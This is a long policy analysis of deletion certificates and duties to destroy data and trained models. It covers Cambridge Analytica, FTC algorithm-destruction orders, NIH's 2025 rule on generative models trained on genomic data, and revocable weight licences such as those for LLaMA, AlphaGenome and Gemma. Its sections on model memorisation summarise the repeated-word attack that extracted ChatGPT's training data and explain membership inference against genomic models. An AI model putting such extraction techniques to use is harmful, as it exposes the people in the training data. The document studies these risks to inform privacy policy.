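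A survey firm paid about 270,000 people to take a personality test through an app and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. About half of the first participants refused to give access. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 ruling by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the app then displayed a promise not to download names "or any other identifiable information", but it collected participants' Facebook IDs.

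Kogan used the test answers to work out which "likes" went with which personality traits. He could then predict scores for the participants' friends, who had never taken the test. He matched the scores to American voter records and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica. By May 2015 the firm had scores and some of the underlying Facebook data for about 30 million Americans.

### Six assurances

The Guardian reported on the arrangement on 11 December 2015. Facebook contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores. Facebook told Cambridge Analytica to delete the scores and Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. The Canadian regulators list the replies, with dates that appear to come from Facebook.

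| Date | Who replied | What they told Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2016 | Cambridge Analytica | It had deleted the data |
| 11 June 2016 | Kogan | He had deleted the data, but had given Cambridge Analytica underlying Facebook data as well as scores |
| 7 July 2016 | A neuroscience laboratory at the University of Toronto | It had deleted the data Kogan gave it |
| 16 August 2016 | Eunoia Technologies, a company owned by a former Cambridge Analytica employee | It had deleted the data Kogan gave it |
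| 6 September 2016 | SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group | It had deleted the data |
| 3 April 2017 | SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica | They had received underlying data as well as scores, and had deleted everything |

Kogan's certificate was more useful than a bare promise because it contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had told Facebook in December, when both had mentioned only scores. Facebook also learned at this point that he had supplied data to the Toronto laboratory and Eunoia. Cambridge Analytica's incomplete account of what it had received gave Facebook good reason to doubt the firm's January confirmation, but almost ten months passed before Facebook had a formal certificate from the firm.

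Alexander Nix, the chief executive, signed that certificate, stating that all the Facebook data from Kogan's app had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". Facebook told a US Senate committee in its written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2018), that the certificates it had collected also covered derivatives. The passage of Nix's certificate that the ICO later quoted mentions Facebook data but not models.

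Facebook had its own incentive not to look further, because finding a surviving copy would have made its public statements much harder to defend. The SEC alleges that more than 30 employees knew about the transfer while the company was telling investors that misuse of data was only a risk. In March 2017, Facebook's press office told reporters that its investigation had found nothing "that suggests wrongdoing". Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Hunton's note *Facebook to Settle with SEC for $100 Million*.

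The ICO also fined Facebook £500,000. According to another law firm's summary, Bird & Bird's *Facebook*, the ICO found that Facebook had never checked whether Kogan was keeping his promise to use the data only for research. Archives may face a milder form of the same pressure, since an archive that finds a retained copy may have to tell participants and regulators.

### What investigators found on the computers

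The ICO demanded access to Cambridge Analytica's offices on 7 March 2018 but didn't get a warrant until 23 March, which gave the firm 16 days' notice. Investigators searched the offices that night. According to the ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*, they seized servers that the firm had disconnected from its systems and that they wouldn't have seen in the inspection it had offered. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) adds that some disconnected servers were physically damaged, and that analysts tried to recover material from their components. It doesn't attribute the damage to anyone.

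The evidence came to 42 laptops and other computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, including material that other people had handed over. The ICO (2020) sent Parliament its final account in October 2020, two and a half years after the search. No archive could carry out an investigation of this size for each of hundreds of closed projects.

Investigators reconstructed the deletions mainly from emails and interviews with former employees. In early 2016, staff searched the servers by keyword for Kogan's data and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts that deleted more data from linked databases and backup files. The deleted material included a database called "kogan_import" and files stored in Amazon's cloud. Cambridge Analytica therefore still held some of the data more than a year after first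 telling Facebook that they were gone, and SCL's assurance of September 2016 was also wrong.

This doesn't prove that anyone lied in 2016. Someone who searches by keyword finds only the files that contain the keyword, and may honestly believe there are no others. The ICO found emails in which staff were trying to work out whether they had deleted the data, and it found confusion about how well the deletion had worked. It attributed the firm's use of several email accounts to ordinary practice. But it also found that, towards the end, the firm was planning to move its data offshore to escape the ICO's scrutiny. The firm collapsed before it could do so.

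The April 2017 certificate is harder to judge, because staff did delete data at about that time. However, employees told the ICO that efforts to delete the data had continued until just after it announced its investigation, which it formally opened in May 2017. If the employees meant the May 2017 opening, staff were still deleting data after Nix had certified that none were left.

Employees also said that some of the firm's "proprietary data models", which it had derived from the Facebook data, might have survived. The firm had merged Kogan's scores into a much larger database of voters and consumers, used machine learning to predict political leanings from the combined records, and added those predictions to the database. Deleting "kogan_import" would not have removed the merged scores or the models, and a search for Kogan's name could easily have missed a column of personality scores in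 a voter file.

Copies had also spread beyond Cambridge Analytica, so wiping all its servers wouldn't have deleted them. The ICO found data in several people's Gmail accounts and evidence that Kogan's data had gone to other organisations, including the universities of Cambridge and Toronto.

### Findings and claims

Press reports, regulators' allegations and forensic findings on this case are easy to confuse, and they differ in strength.

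| Claim | Where it comes from | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica still had data after its January 2016 confirmation | ICO, from emails, interviews and traces of the deletions | Well |
| It kept models after the April 2017 certificate | Employees, who told the ICO that this might have happened | Plausible, but the ICO didn't confirm it |
| It hadn't deleted the data by March 2018 | New York Times reporters, according to the SEC | Partly: the ICO found what looked like excerpts of Kogan's data, but didn't report finding the full dataset on the firm's servers |
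| People or organisations still had the data or models in 2019 | FTC | The ICO's discoveries make it likely, but nobody contested it before the FTC |

The FTC's claim rests on uncontested allegations, although it sounds like the result of an investigation. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so FTC rules allowed the commissioners to treat the allegations as fact. Phillips also wrote that "individuals or other entities" still had the material, which doesn't establish that Cambridge Analytica itself did.

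In July 2018, the ICO said the copies it had found on other systems potentially called the accuracy of the deletion certificates into question. In its final letter, it didn't declare Nix's certificate false. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior people refused to be interviewed. Investigators couldn't always tell whether a dataset had come from Kogan's app, or whether the firm had used his data in a particular campaign.

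Facebook eventually wanted to check the certificates too. In October 2018, it told the Senate committee that it was seeking a forensic audit of Cambridge Analytica's systems, but that the ICO had the only known copy of them. By then, Facebook had been relying on Nix's signature for 18 months.

### Orders to destroy algorithms

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued in November 2019, required the firm to destroy everything the app had collected from consumers and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from it. Without the requirement on work product, the firm could have deleted the Facebook records and kept the ability to predict voters' personalities, which was what it had paid for. Kogan and Nix accepted similar terms, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica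 CEO*. NIH now places a comparable duty on researchers who train models on its controlled data.

The phrase "in whole or in part" has no lower limit. A company would have to delete a model trained on ten datasets even if only one came from the app. This makes the rule hard to evade by mixing data, but a company could lose a model to which the forbidden data contributed very little.

The firm had to destroy the material within ten days of the order taking effect, or of getting the material back from a government agency such as the ICO. It then had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, because Facebook's certificates had revealed only some of them. The FTC could copy the firm's records and computer equipment, although by then little of the firm was left to inspect.

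The ICO had a more reliable method for the machines it had seized. Before returning material to SCL's administrators, its staff made sure, where necessary, that data, models and derivatives had been destroyed. It arranged for its forensic contractor to destroy items that nobody would admit to owning. This is good evidence that the files on those devices were destroyed, because the people deleting them had no use for them. For copies elsewhere, the ICO required the people it had contacted to "certify deletion", as Facebook had done.

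The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a sworn statement. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which settled in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops, also had to tell outside firms to delete its images and anything developed from them.

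The FTC can demand records and further sworn reports under orders like these, and a company that violates an order risks heavy penalties. Still, the main evidence of destruction is the company's own certification. The threat of a perjury charge should make executives more careful about signing and may deter some from lying, but it doesn't address copies of the model that they don't know exist.

### What the certificates were worth

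A deletion certificate is evidence only if recipients who kept a copy of the data are less likely to sign it than recipients who deleted it.

Cambridge Analytica would probably have signed the certificate whether or not it had deleted the data. It and SCL had spent more than $500,000 on the project, they sold political targeting based on the results, and refusing to sign would have invited the scrutiny they wanted to avoid. Facebook should therefore have treated the certificate as almost no evidence of deletion. Asking for it may still have helped, since staff deleted the backups and linked databases around the time Nix had to sign.

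This single case, which became known because journalists exposed it, does not give a failure rate for academic users. Cambridge Analytica was a business that had obtained the data in breach of the rules, whereas most researchers closing a dbGaP or UK Biobank project had permission and have little further use for the files. One of the six assurances came from a university laboratory in Toronto, but there seems to be no published search of its computers to check the assurance against.

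For universities, the firm's mistakes in early 2016 are more relevant than its motives. Staff searched for the obvious files but missed the backups and linked databases, and a research group closing a project in good faith could just as easily do the same.

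## The NIH rule that trained models be destroyed at close-out

A laboratory that wipes its dbGaP files may still have a model trained on them. In March 2025, NIH tried to close this gap for generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, such as text or artificial genomes. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081) classes models trained on controlled-access genomic data as Data Derivatives, so researchers must destroy them at close-out. This rule applies even to researchers who have done nothing wrong, whereas the FTC had ordered companies to destroy algorithms as a penalty for misusing data.

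### What the notice requires

Researchers may continue to train generative models if NIH has approved that use of the data. Until NIH issues further guidance, they may share a model or its parameters (weights) only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they "may not retain" the model or its parameters after close-out. They can't paste controlled data into public AI tools, because that would give the data to a company outside the agreement.

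Some of the notice's wording is loose. It says that "sharing, retaining, or training" generative models on the data may risk disclosure and "thus, violates" the ban on passing data to others. Read literally, that makes training a breach, although the notice later allows it. *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data*, a summary from the National Cancer Institute, one of NIH's institutes, is more coherent. It says that these activities may disclose data and that disclosure would be the breach.

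The notice doesn't define "generative" either. A model that only estimates someone's risk of diabetes wouldn't normally count as generative, but it can still carry information about the people in its training data, and dbGaP's general definition of a derivative might cover it. A laboratory would know that it had to destroy a generative model, but would have to guess whether it also had to destroy the diabetes model.

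The rule for models is also stricter than the rule for data. Term 13 of the Data Use Certification lets an institution keep encrypted data to support published findings, but the notice has no such exception for models. A laboratory could apparently keep participants' genomes but have to delete a model that contains much less information about them. If it also kept its code and settings, it could later train a nearly equivalent model to answer a challenge to its results.

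NIH's stated reason for the difference is leakage, but it is hard to see why an encrypted model is a greater leakage risk than the encrypted data. A reasonable argument for the difference is that researchers may use the retained data only to defend old findings, whereas a working model is convenient for unapproved new research.

### How a model can reveal its training data

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months after the notice, explains that generative models may "memorize and leak underlying data". Training adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the examples it has seen. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as which genetic variants tend to occur together. But it may also assign one person's sequence such a high probability that it reproduces the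 rest when given the first part.

NIH lists five publications as examples of research on the problem, three about language models and two about privacy methods in medicine. Judging by their titles, none tests a generative model trained on genomes. The best known is a 2023 experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200.

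This shows that a model can contain records it never produces in ordinary use, but not how often a genomic model would contain them. Web pages often appear many times in a language model's training data, which makes memorisation more likely, while a participant's genome usually appears once in a dataset. But genomic datasets are small, and researchers may run through them many times during training.

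A model's size also limits how much data it can store. If a dataset records a million variants per person at two bits each, one person's data take up 250 kilobytes. A model with 100 million weights of two bytes each occupies 200 megabytes, enough to hold 800 people's data even without compression. A model with 10,000 such weights occupies 20 kilobytes, less than a tenth of one person's data. The notice treats the two models alike, even though the smaller one couldn't store anyone's full record.

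A model can still expose someone without reproducing their record. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's genome, perhaps from a consumer DNA test, checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the genomes of similar people. If so, that person was probably in the training data. When everyone in the study had the same disease, being in the training data reveals a diagnosis. A similar danger led NIH to put genotype data under controlled access.

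How much the attacker learns depends on what they suspected beforehand. A test might correctly flag 60% of participants and wrongly flag 5% of other people. If one person in a thousand took part, a flagged person has only about a 1.2% chance of being a participant. If the attacker already thought the chance was 50%, a flag raises it to about 92%. An employer who had heard a rumour that someone took part could therefore become fairly sure, while a journalist testing strangers would learn almost nothing.

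Researchers can limit this risk during training. One of NIH's questions was about technologies that might do so, and the best-defined is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the training process. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, and M the training procedure. In the simplest version, for any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less the finished model can depend on any one person. With ε = 1, the attacker who began at 50% could never get above 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection. The noise also makes models less accurate, and it tends to obscure rare variants most, which geneticists are often looking for.

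The evidence supports caution about sharing models but doesn't show that every model is dangerous. A blanket rule has practical advantages. Access committees probably don't have the staff to test each model, nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a model that withstands today's attacks may fail against better ones later. These are good reasons to stop researchers from publishing weights, but weaker reasons to make a laboratory delete a model that it would otherwise keep encrypted on the server that held the data.

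### Closing out a laboratory with a model

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model on the genotypes of 5,000 dbGaP participants that will generate artificial genomes for software tests. During training, the lab saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages, so it can resume after a crash. It then makes three fine-tuned versions by training the base model further on data from patients with particular diseases. A collaborator at another university, who has her own approval, copies the base model onto her cluster.

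That makes 24 files on the laboratory's server and one on the cluster. A nightly backup of the server brings the total to 49. If the software that tracks the experiments also uploads checkpoints to a cloud service, there are more.

When the project closes, the laboratory must destroy the base model, the checkpoints, the fine-tuned versions and all their backups. NIH makes no exception for early checkpoints, which may have memorised very little. If the laboratory had started from a public model trained on open data, it could keep the original download and would have to destroy only what it had trained on dbGaP data. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes to the original weights. The laboratory must destroy that file too, because it consists of parameters.

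The collaborator can apparently keep her copy, because the notice ties the duty to destroy a model to a project's close-out, and her own project is still running. The model would then legally be kept after the project that produced it had ended. This may change under NIH's new access system, which lets collaborators join the lead investigator's application, since a single close-out would cover both universities. The notice also doesn't specify whether a collaborator must be approved for the same datasets, though accepting approval for a different study would make little sense.

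Other things the laboratory has made are harder to classify.

| What the laboratory has | Reason to think it must go | Reason to think it may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, lists of numbers that the model computed to summarise each participant's genome | Each row comes from one person's controlled data, which fits the general definition of a derivative | The notice names only models and parameters |
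| Artificial genomes that the model generated | Some may be near-copies of real participants | They describe people who don't exist, if the model worked as intended |
| A distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the first | Memorised records can pass into it through the first model's outputs | It may never have processed a real record |
| Weights posted online before March 2025 | NIH presents the notice as a reminder of existing terms | The notice says nothing about recalling models already published |

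The laboratory should almost certainly destroy the embeddings. Two careful investigators might reach opposite conclusions about artificial genomes and distilled models. The laboratory can take down its own page hosting the published weights, but it cannot delete the copies that strangers have downloaded.

### What NIH could see

NIH would have a good chance of knowing that the model existed, because the laboratory needed approval to train it and the progress reports and papers would probably describe it. A committee member reading the close-out report could ask what had happened to the weights. However, dbGaP's close-out form has no question about models, so the investigator ticks the same box as someone who only ran a regression.

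An inspector would find a retained model harder to recognise than retained data. A search for participant codes or genotype files would not detect a file of weights, and a model trained on dbGaP data looks much like one trained on open data.

Someone would first have to find a suspect model, but NIH could then test whether it was trained on a study's data, because NIH has the original data. If a membership test flagged 7% of participants and 5% of comparable people who weren't in the study, it would be nearly useless for telling whether any one person took part. Over 5,000 people in each group, though, NIH would expect 350 flags against 250, a gap of more than four standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. The two groups would have to match closely in ancestry and in how laboratories had measured their DNA.

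### Putting off the duty by renewing

The notice expressly lets researchers who don't want to destroy a model ask to renew an expiring project, so that they can keep using the model until guidance arrives. Since dbGaP approvals last a year, a laboratory whose approval was due to expire in April 2025 will already have needed two renewals.

Renewal applies to the whole project, so a laboratory that renews to keep its model also keeps the participants' data and its backups. A rule intended to reduce the risk of disclosure therefore gives researchers a reason to hold the most sensitive files longer. NIH could avoid this by letting researchers destroy the data and keep the model, registered separately with a named location and a review date.

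Not everyone can renew. Investigators who change universities must close out first, so they would lose the model unless a colleague took over the project. Institutions in the countries that NIH barred in 2025 presumably could not renew either.

### Guidance that hasn't arrived

In May 2025, NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause. It said it intended to explain how researchers could "retain and share" generative models, which suggests that it doesn't see destruction as a permanent requirement. NIH took comments until 16 July and lists the responses in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

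As of early December 2026, more than 20 months after the notice, NIH doesn't appear to have issued the guidance. NIH's web page of policies for AI research, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists none. That is weak evidence, because the page also omits the March 2025 notice and still describes a change due in May 2025 as upcoming.

The controlled-access policy that NIH proposed in December 2025 (NIH, 2025) didn't settle the matter. None of its three specific questions is about generative models, and much of the argument since has been about other topics. For example, the first two comments in NIH's compilation are from University of California researchers who object to the security standard. One of them, Susan Tapert, points out that the government wrote the standard for information that could affect national security.

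The broader complaints about the proposal also bear on the rule about models. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, warned that the proposal would be a "tremendous burden" and said it lacked a risk-based approach. The University of California supported NIH's goals but wanted substantial clarification before the policy became final. In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), AMIA, an association of more than 6,000 health informatics professionals, urged NIH to consider context, safeguards and intended use instead of relying on data type alone. It also asked for rules that "explicitly enable reproducible and secure AI development".

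AMIA's letter doesn't mention the duty to destroy models, so the association shouldn't be counted as an opponent. But its reasoning would lead to a narrower rule, one that treated a small model trained with strong differential privacy differently from a large one that could reproduce its training data. Reproducibility is another reason for a narrower rule, since other scientists can't examine a model that its makers have had to delete.

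A risk-based rule needs someone to assess the risk. If investigators do it themselves, NIH will again be relying on self-certification, this time about noise settings and attack tests that a signing official is unlikely to understand. Supporters of the blanket rule can fairly say that everyone can at least follow an instruction to delete the model.

In its proposal, NIH also asked for views on a possible compromise for imputation servers, which use a reference panel of real people's genomes to fill in gaps in the genotypes that researchers upload. NIH allows these servers in limited cases, such as one run for its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days, but it currently forbids approved users to build their own. The compromise would let them do so if they protected the panel against attacks, met NIH's security standards, and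 used a server funded or operated by NIH or another federal agency.

The same arrangement could work for generative models. The laboratory would transfer its model to a federal server before close-out and delete its own copies, and other researchers would send queries without receiving the weights. Term 13 already lets NIH direct a group to transfer derivatives to a controlled-access repository. Queries could still expose training data, as Nasr and colleagues showed by extracting ChatGPT's through its public interface. But the server's operator could limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and switch the model off, none of which NIH can do with a file on a university's disk.

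### UK Biobank's more permissive contract

UK Biobank's agreement, by contrast, apparently lets an institution keep a trained model after the project ends.

In UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the committee nevertheless accepted that trained models might reproduce participants' data, and said that its review of the subject, already "a matter of current focus", should be faster. It also wanted a statistical analysis of whether the latest models, including Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, could help someone identify participants from other information. The outside research it recommended would also cover ways to reduce the risk, such as differential privacy. None of its nine recommendations would require researchers to destroy a model.

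UK Biobank may not need such a rule for future projects, because researchers will train their models on its platform and will need its approval to take results out. Staff doing the planned checks can recognise a table with one row per participant, but they can't tell by reading 100 million weights whether a model has memorised anyone's data. UK Biobank could test each model before releasing it, or keep models on the platform and let researchers use them there.

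UK Biobank's only controls over models that researchers have already taken away are the contract and the destruction form, and the form has no question about models. A group could delete every file it had received, complete the form truthfully, and keep a model that can still reproduce some of the records.

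## Model weights handed out on revocable terms

Some developers give approved researchers a copy of a model's weights and reserve the right to withdraw permission later. They want to control the model itself, either to keep out commercial users or to prevent misuse, whereas NIH wants trained models destroyed because they may contain participants' data. Meta shared weights on these terms in 2023 and lost control of them in about a week.

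### Meta's LLaMA release

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and agree to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that Meta said it would approve people case by case. Approved researchers could download the weights and run them on their own machines.

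A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others. Several torrents were soon circulating, and someone proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add a torrent link. Other users put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a file from their own servers, so the requests may have made LLaMA a little harder for casual users to find. But no single company hosts a torrent, and if one person stops sharing the file, the others can continue. In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta about the leak and asked how it had assessed the risks of the release. Their announcement, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023),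 described LLaMA as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

The senators also thought that Meta's vetting had been minimal. They may have been right, but the leak is weak evidence of that. Even a strict committee could have approved the person who leaked the files, or someone could have broken into an approved researcher's computer.

The LLaMA leak didn't test a duty to delete, because the approved researchers still had permission when the weights got out. Even if Meta had then revoked that permission and every approved researcher had deleted their copies, the torrents would have been unaffected. Deletion at the end of a project can only help if the weights haven't leaked by then.

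### Requesting AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind announced it without releasing the code or the weights. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* reports that critics said this hindered transparency and reproducibility, and that the company then released the code and offered academics the weights on request. According to the code's home page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the code is now under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, but people may use the weights only if they get them directly from Google.

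The request form for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 parameters limits their use to non-commercial work by or for organisations such as universities, research institutes, non-profits and government bodies. Applicants give their name, country, work email address, employer and a link to a public web page showing that the employer exists. Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to reply within three business days. Approved users can't publish the parameters, share them outside their organisation, or use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model.

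Google puts a unique identifier, tied to one request, in each parameters file and keeps time-stamped records of downloads so it can investigate violations. If a file leaked with its identifier intact, Google could trace it to a request, much as UK Biobank traced the files on Xianyu to particular projects. The identifier wouldn't help Google find a copy that hadn't leaked.

The form's summary of the main rules gives no end date and doesn't mention deletion. The detailed obligations are in separate terms of use, so the summary doesn't prompt a scientist to consider where copies will go or how to remove them.

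Universities have interpreted the sharing rule differently. The Ohio Supercomputer Center stopped keeping the parameters in a central location because of the terms, according to its *AlphaFold 3* page. Boston University has each user request and download a personal copy. Michigan State University lets people use an institutional copy once they acknowledge the terms. In its *AlphaFold 3* instructions, Oregon State University asks users to forward Google's approval email before staff let them use the parameters.

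Suppose 40 researchers at one university use AlphaFold 3. If they share a copy kept by the university, an administrator can delete it and its backups and block all 40 people the same afternoon. If each researcher has a personal copy, as a cautious reading of the rule against sharing would require, deletion is harder because the university must find 40 copies, some perhaps on laptops. However, a leaked personal copy would be traceable to one person, while a leaked shared copy would be traceable only to whoever had requested it.

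### What Google asks for when permission ends

Google DeepMind has published detailed termination rules for AlphaGenome, a newer model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. The company's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use*, last modified in December 2025, don't apply to AlphaFold 3, but they show what it has asked of scientists who hold a similar kind of file.

Under the AlphaGenome terms, Google can end a user's permission "at any time", whether or not the user has breached them. The user must then "immediately delete" all copies of the parameters, every prediction made with them and every derivative. Derivatives include modified versions of the model, other models trained to behave like it, and visual representations substantially derived from the predictions, so a scientist would apparently have to delete charts of her old results. dbGaP lets institutions keep encrypted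 data to defend a published finding, but the AlphaGenome terms have no such exception.

The terms don't require the user to certify deletion, keep a list of copies or admit an inspector. This provides weaker evidence of deletion than the bare promise on the earlier scale, because the user makes her promise when she accepts the terms and Google receives no confirmation when her permission ends.

Permission also has no expiry date, and the terms don't require users to delete anything when they stop using AlphaGenome. A laboratory that finished its project could leave the weights on its server indefinitely without breaking the terms, unless Google ended its permission.

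Users can pass AlphaGenome's parameters to other non-commercial organisations as long as they include the terms, and they don't have to tell Google who received them. If Google terminates a user's permission, the user must delete the copies in their "possession or control", which wouldn't normally include a copy they passed to another university. The terms bind that university too, but Google can't send it a termination notice without knowing it has the parameters.

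These terms may suit a model that Google is content to see widely used in academic research, but they would be a poor template for a developer that wanted to limit a dangerous biological model to verified scientists. That developer would at least need to ban onward sharing (as Google does with AlphaFold 3), set an end date, and require users to account for every copy when permission ends. Google DeepMind can ask people who use AlphaGenome through its online service to verify their name and organisation, but a check like that wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show what is on someone's disks two years later.

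### Licences for Llama, Gemma and InstaDeep's models

Some developers offer weights to almost anyone who accepts a licence. Nobody approves applicants for a stated purpose, so this isn't controlled access, but many of the licences still require users to delete the weights when permission ends.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Meta can terminate a user's permission for any breach, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Meta used the same wording for Llama 3.2. The "Llama Materials" are Meta's model and documentation, including any portion of them, but users own the modifications they make. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 would still consist largely of Meta's weights, slightly altered, so Meta could argue that the user has to delete it. A smaller model the user trained to imitate Llama 4 needn't contain any of Meta's weights, so the user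 could apparently keep it.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the older models in its Gemma family, are clearer. A user whose permission ends must delete all copies of the model and all "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions and models made to imitate it. The terms apply "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so Google evidently means to bind people who got a copy from someone else. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could perhaps do that for a copy running on its own cloud service, but not for an ordinary weights file on a computer without an internet connection.

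InstaDeep (2025), a British-registered company that develops biological models, calls its licence irrevocable but can end it if a user breaks the terms or the company reasonably suspects a breach. The user must then delete the models. The deletion clause doesn't mention derivative works, which the licence defines separately.

| Model | What ends permission | What the user must delete | Check on deletion |
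|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | Google's decision, for any reason | Parameters, predictions, modified versions and imitations | None |
| Llama 4 | Breach | Meta's model and documentation; unclear for fine-tuned versions | None |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Breach | All copies, modified versions and imitations, but not outputs | None |
| InstaDeep's models | Breach, suspected breach or the user's choice | The licensed models | None |

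None of these licences sets an expiry date. NIH's approvals expire every year, so it can routinely ask what has happened to the data and see which projects haven't answered. Developers that terminate a licence only for a breach must first learn of the breach, and someone who breaks a licence in private is unlikely to tell them.

Google dropped the duty for its newest models when it released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, which doesn't let Google withdraw the copyright licence at will. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement, people had by then downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google presented the change as a way to give developers clearer rights, but Google gave up very little control by making it. If Google had ordered everyone to delete the older models and only one download in a million had left a copy behind, 400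 copies would have remained.

### Copying 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer it in about two minutes if the disks at both ends keep up. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 19 minutes. A home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second needs about three hours.

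A recipient can also shrink the file to 35 gigabytes by storing each parameter in four bits. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but the file then fits on a cheap memory stick.

A developer therefore gains little by revoking permission without warning. A recipient who wants a private copy could have made one at any time while approved, and even a few minutes' notice might be enough at a university with a fast network. NCES gives an institution 30 days to argue against losing its licence, which would be long enough to copy the file more than 20,000 times.

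Monitoring for large transfers might catch some copying on a network the developer controls. On a university's network, the developer would depend on the university's staff to do the monitoring, and a 140-gigabyte transfer might not stand out because that is an ordinary amount of data for a genetics laboratory.

### The chance that at least one copy survives

Suppose a developer revokes permission from n recipients, and each independently keeps a copy with probability q, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody keeps one is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, the chance that a copy survives is 22% for 25 recipients and 87% for 200.

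| Chance that each recipient keeps a copy | At least one survives, 25 recipients | At least one survives, 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 22% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true value of q, but 1% looks optimistic given how easily people forget about backups. To keep the chance of a surviving copy below 5% with 200 recipients, q would have to be below about 1 in 3,900, which no paper form is likely to achieve.

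Recipients also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 24 of the 25 each have a 0.1% chance of keeping a copy, while the last has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one copy survives is again 22%, but turning down the careless applicant would cut it to about 2%. Vetting before release can therefore reduce the risk more than collecting certificates from everyone afterwards, if the developer can identify the careless applicant.

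The recipients' failures may not be independent either. If all 200 kept the weights at one supercomputer centre with a 1% chance of failing to delete them, the chance of a surviving copy would be 1%, not 87%. This is another argument for shared copies, though one break-in at the centre would be enough to steal the weights.

### Whether weights differ from personal data

A single surviving copy of a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of recalling it, whereas each deleted copy of personal data leaves participants a little less exposed. Suppose each of 200 recipients has a 1% chance of keeping a copy, and inspectors then make certain that 100 of them have deleted everything. The expected number of surviving copies falls from two to one, which halves the problem for an archive worried about how many people could look up a participant. But the chance that at least one copy survives falls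 only from 87% to 63%, which is much less useful to a developer that needs every copy gone.

But a forgotten backup doesn't harm anyone until somebody finds and misuses it. If each surviving copy had a 5% chance of reaching someone who would misuse it, the chance of that happening at least once would be about 10% with 200 recipients and 5% with 100. Halving the number of recipients would then halve the risk, as it does for personal data. The contrast between model weights and personal data is strong only if a surviving copy of the weights is very likely to reach someone who would misuse it.

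After a leak like LLaMA's, deleting more copies achieves almost nothing, because anyone who wants the model can download it. The same would be true of a complete health dataset posted on a public site. The more important difference may be that a leaked health record mainly harms the person it describes, while someone who misused a dangerous biological model could harm people with no connection to the research.

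Recipients can also keep much of a model's ability after deleting its weights. A laboratory could put millions of questions to a model, train a smaller one on the answers and then delete every copy of the original, leaving no original weights for an inspector to find. The imitation would usually be less capable, so deleting the original would still limit what the laboratory could do. Google's terms for AlphaGenome and the older Gemma models require users to delete imitations too, but enforcing this would depend on someone recognising them.

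### How long a surviving copy matters

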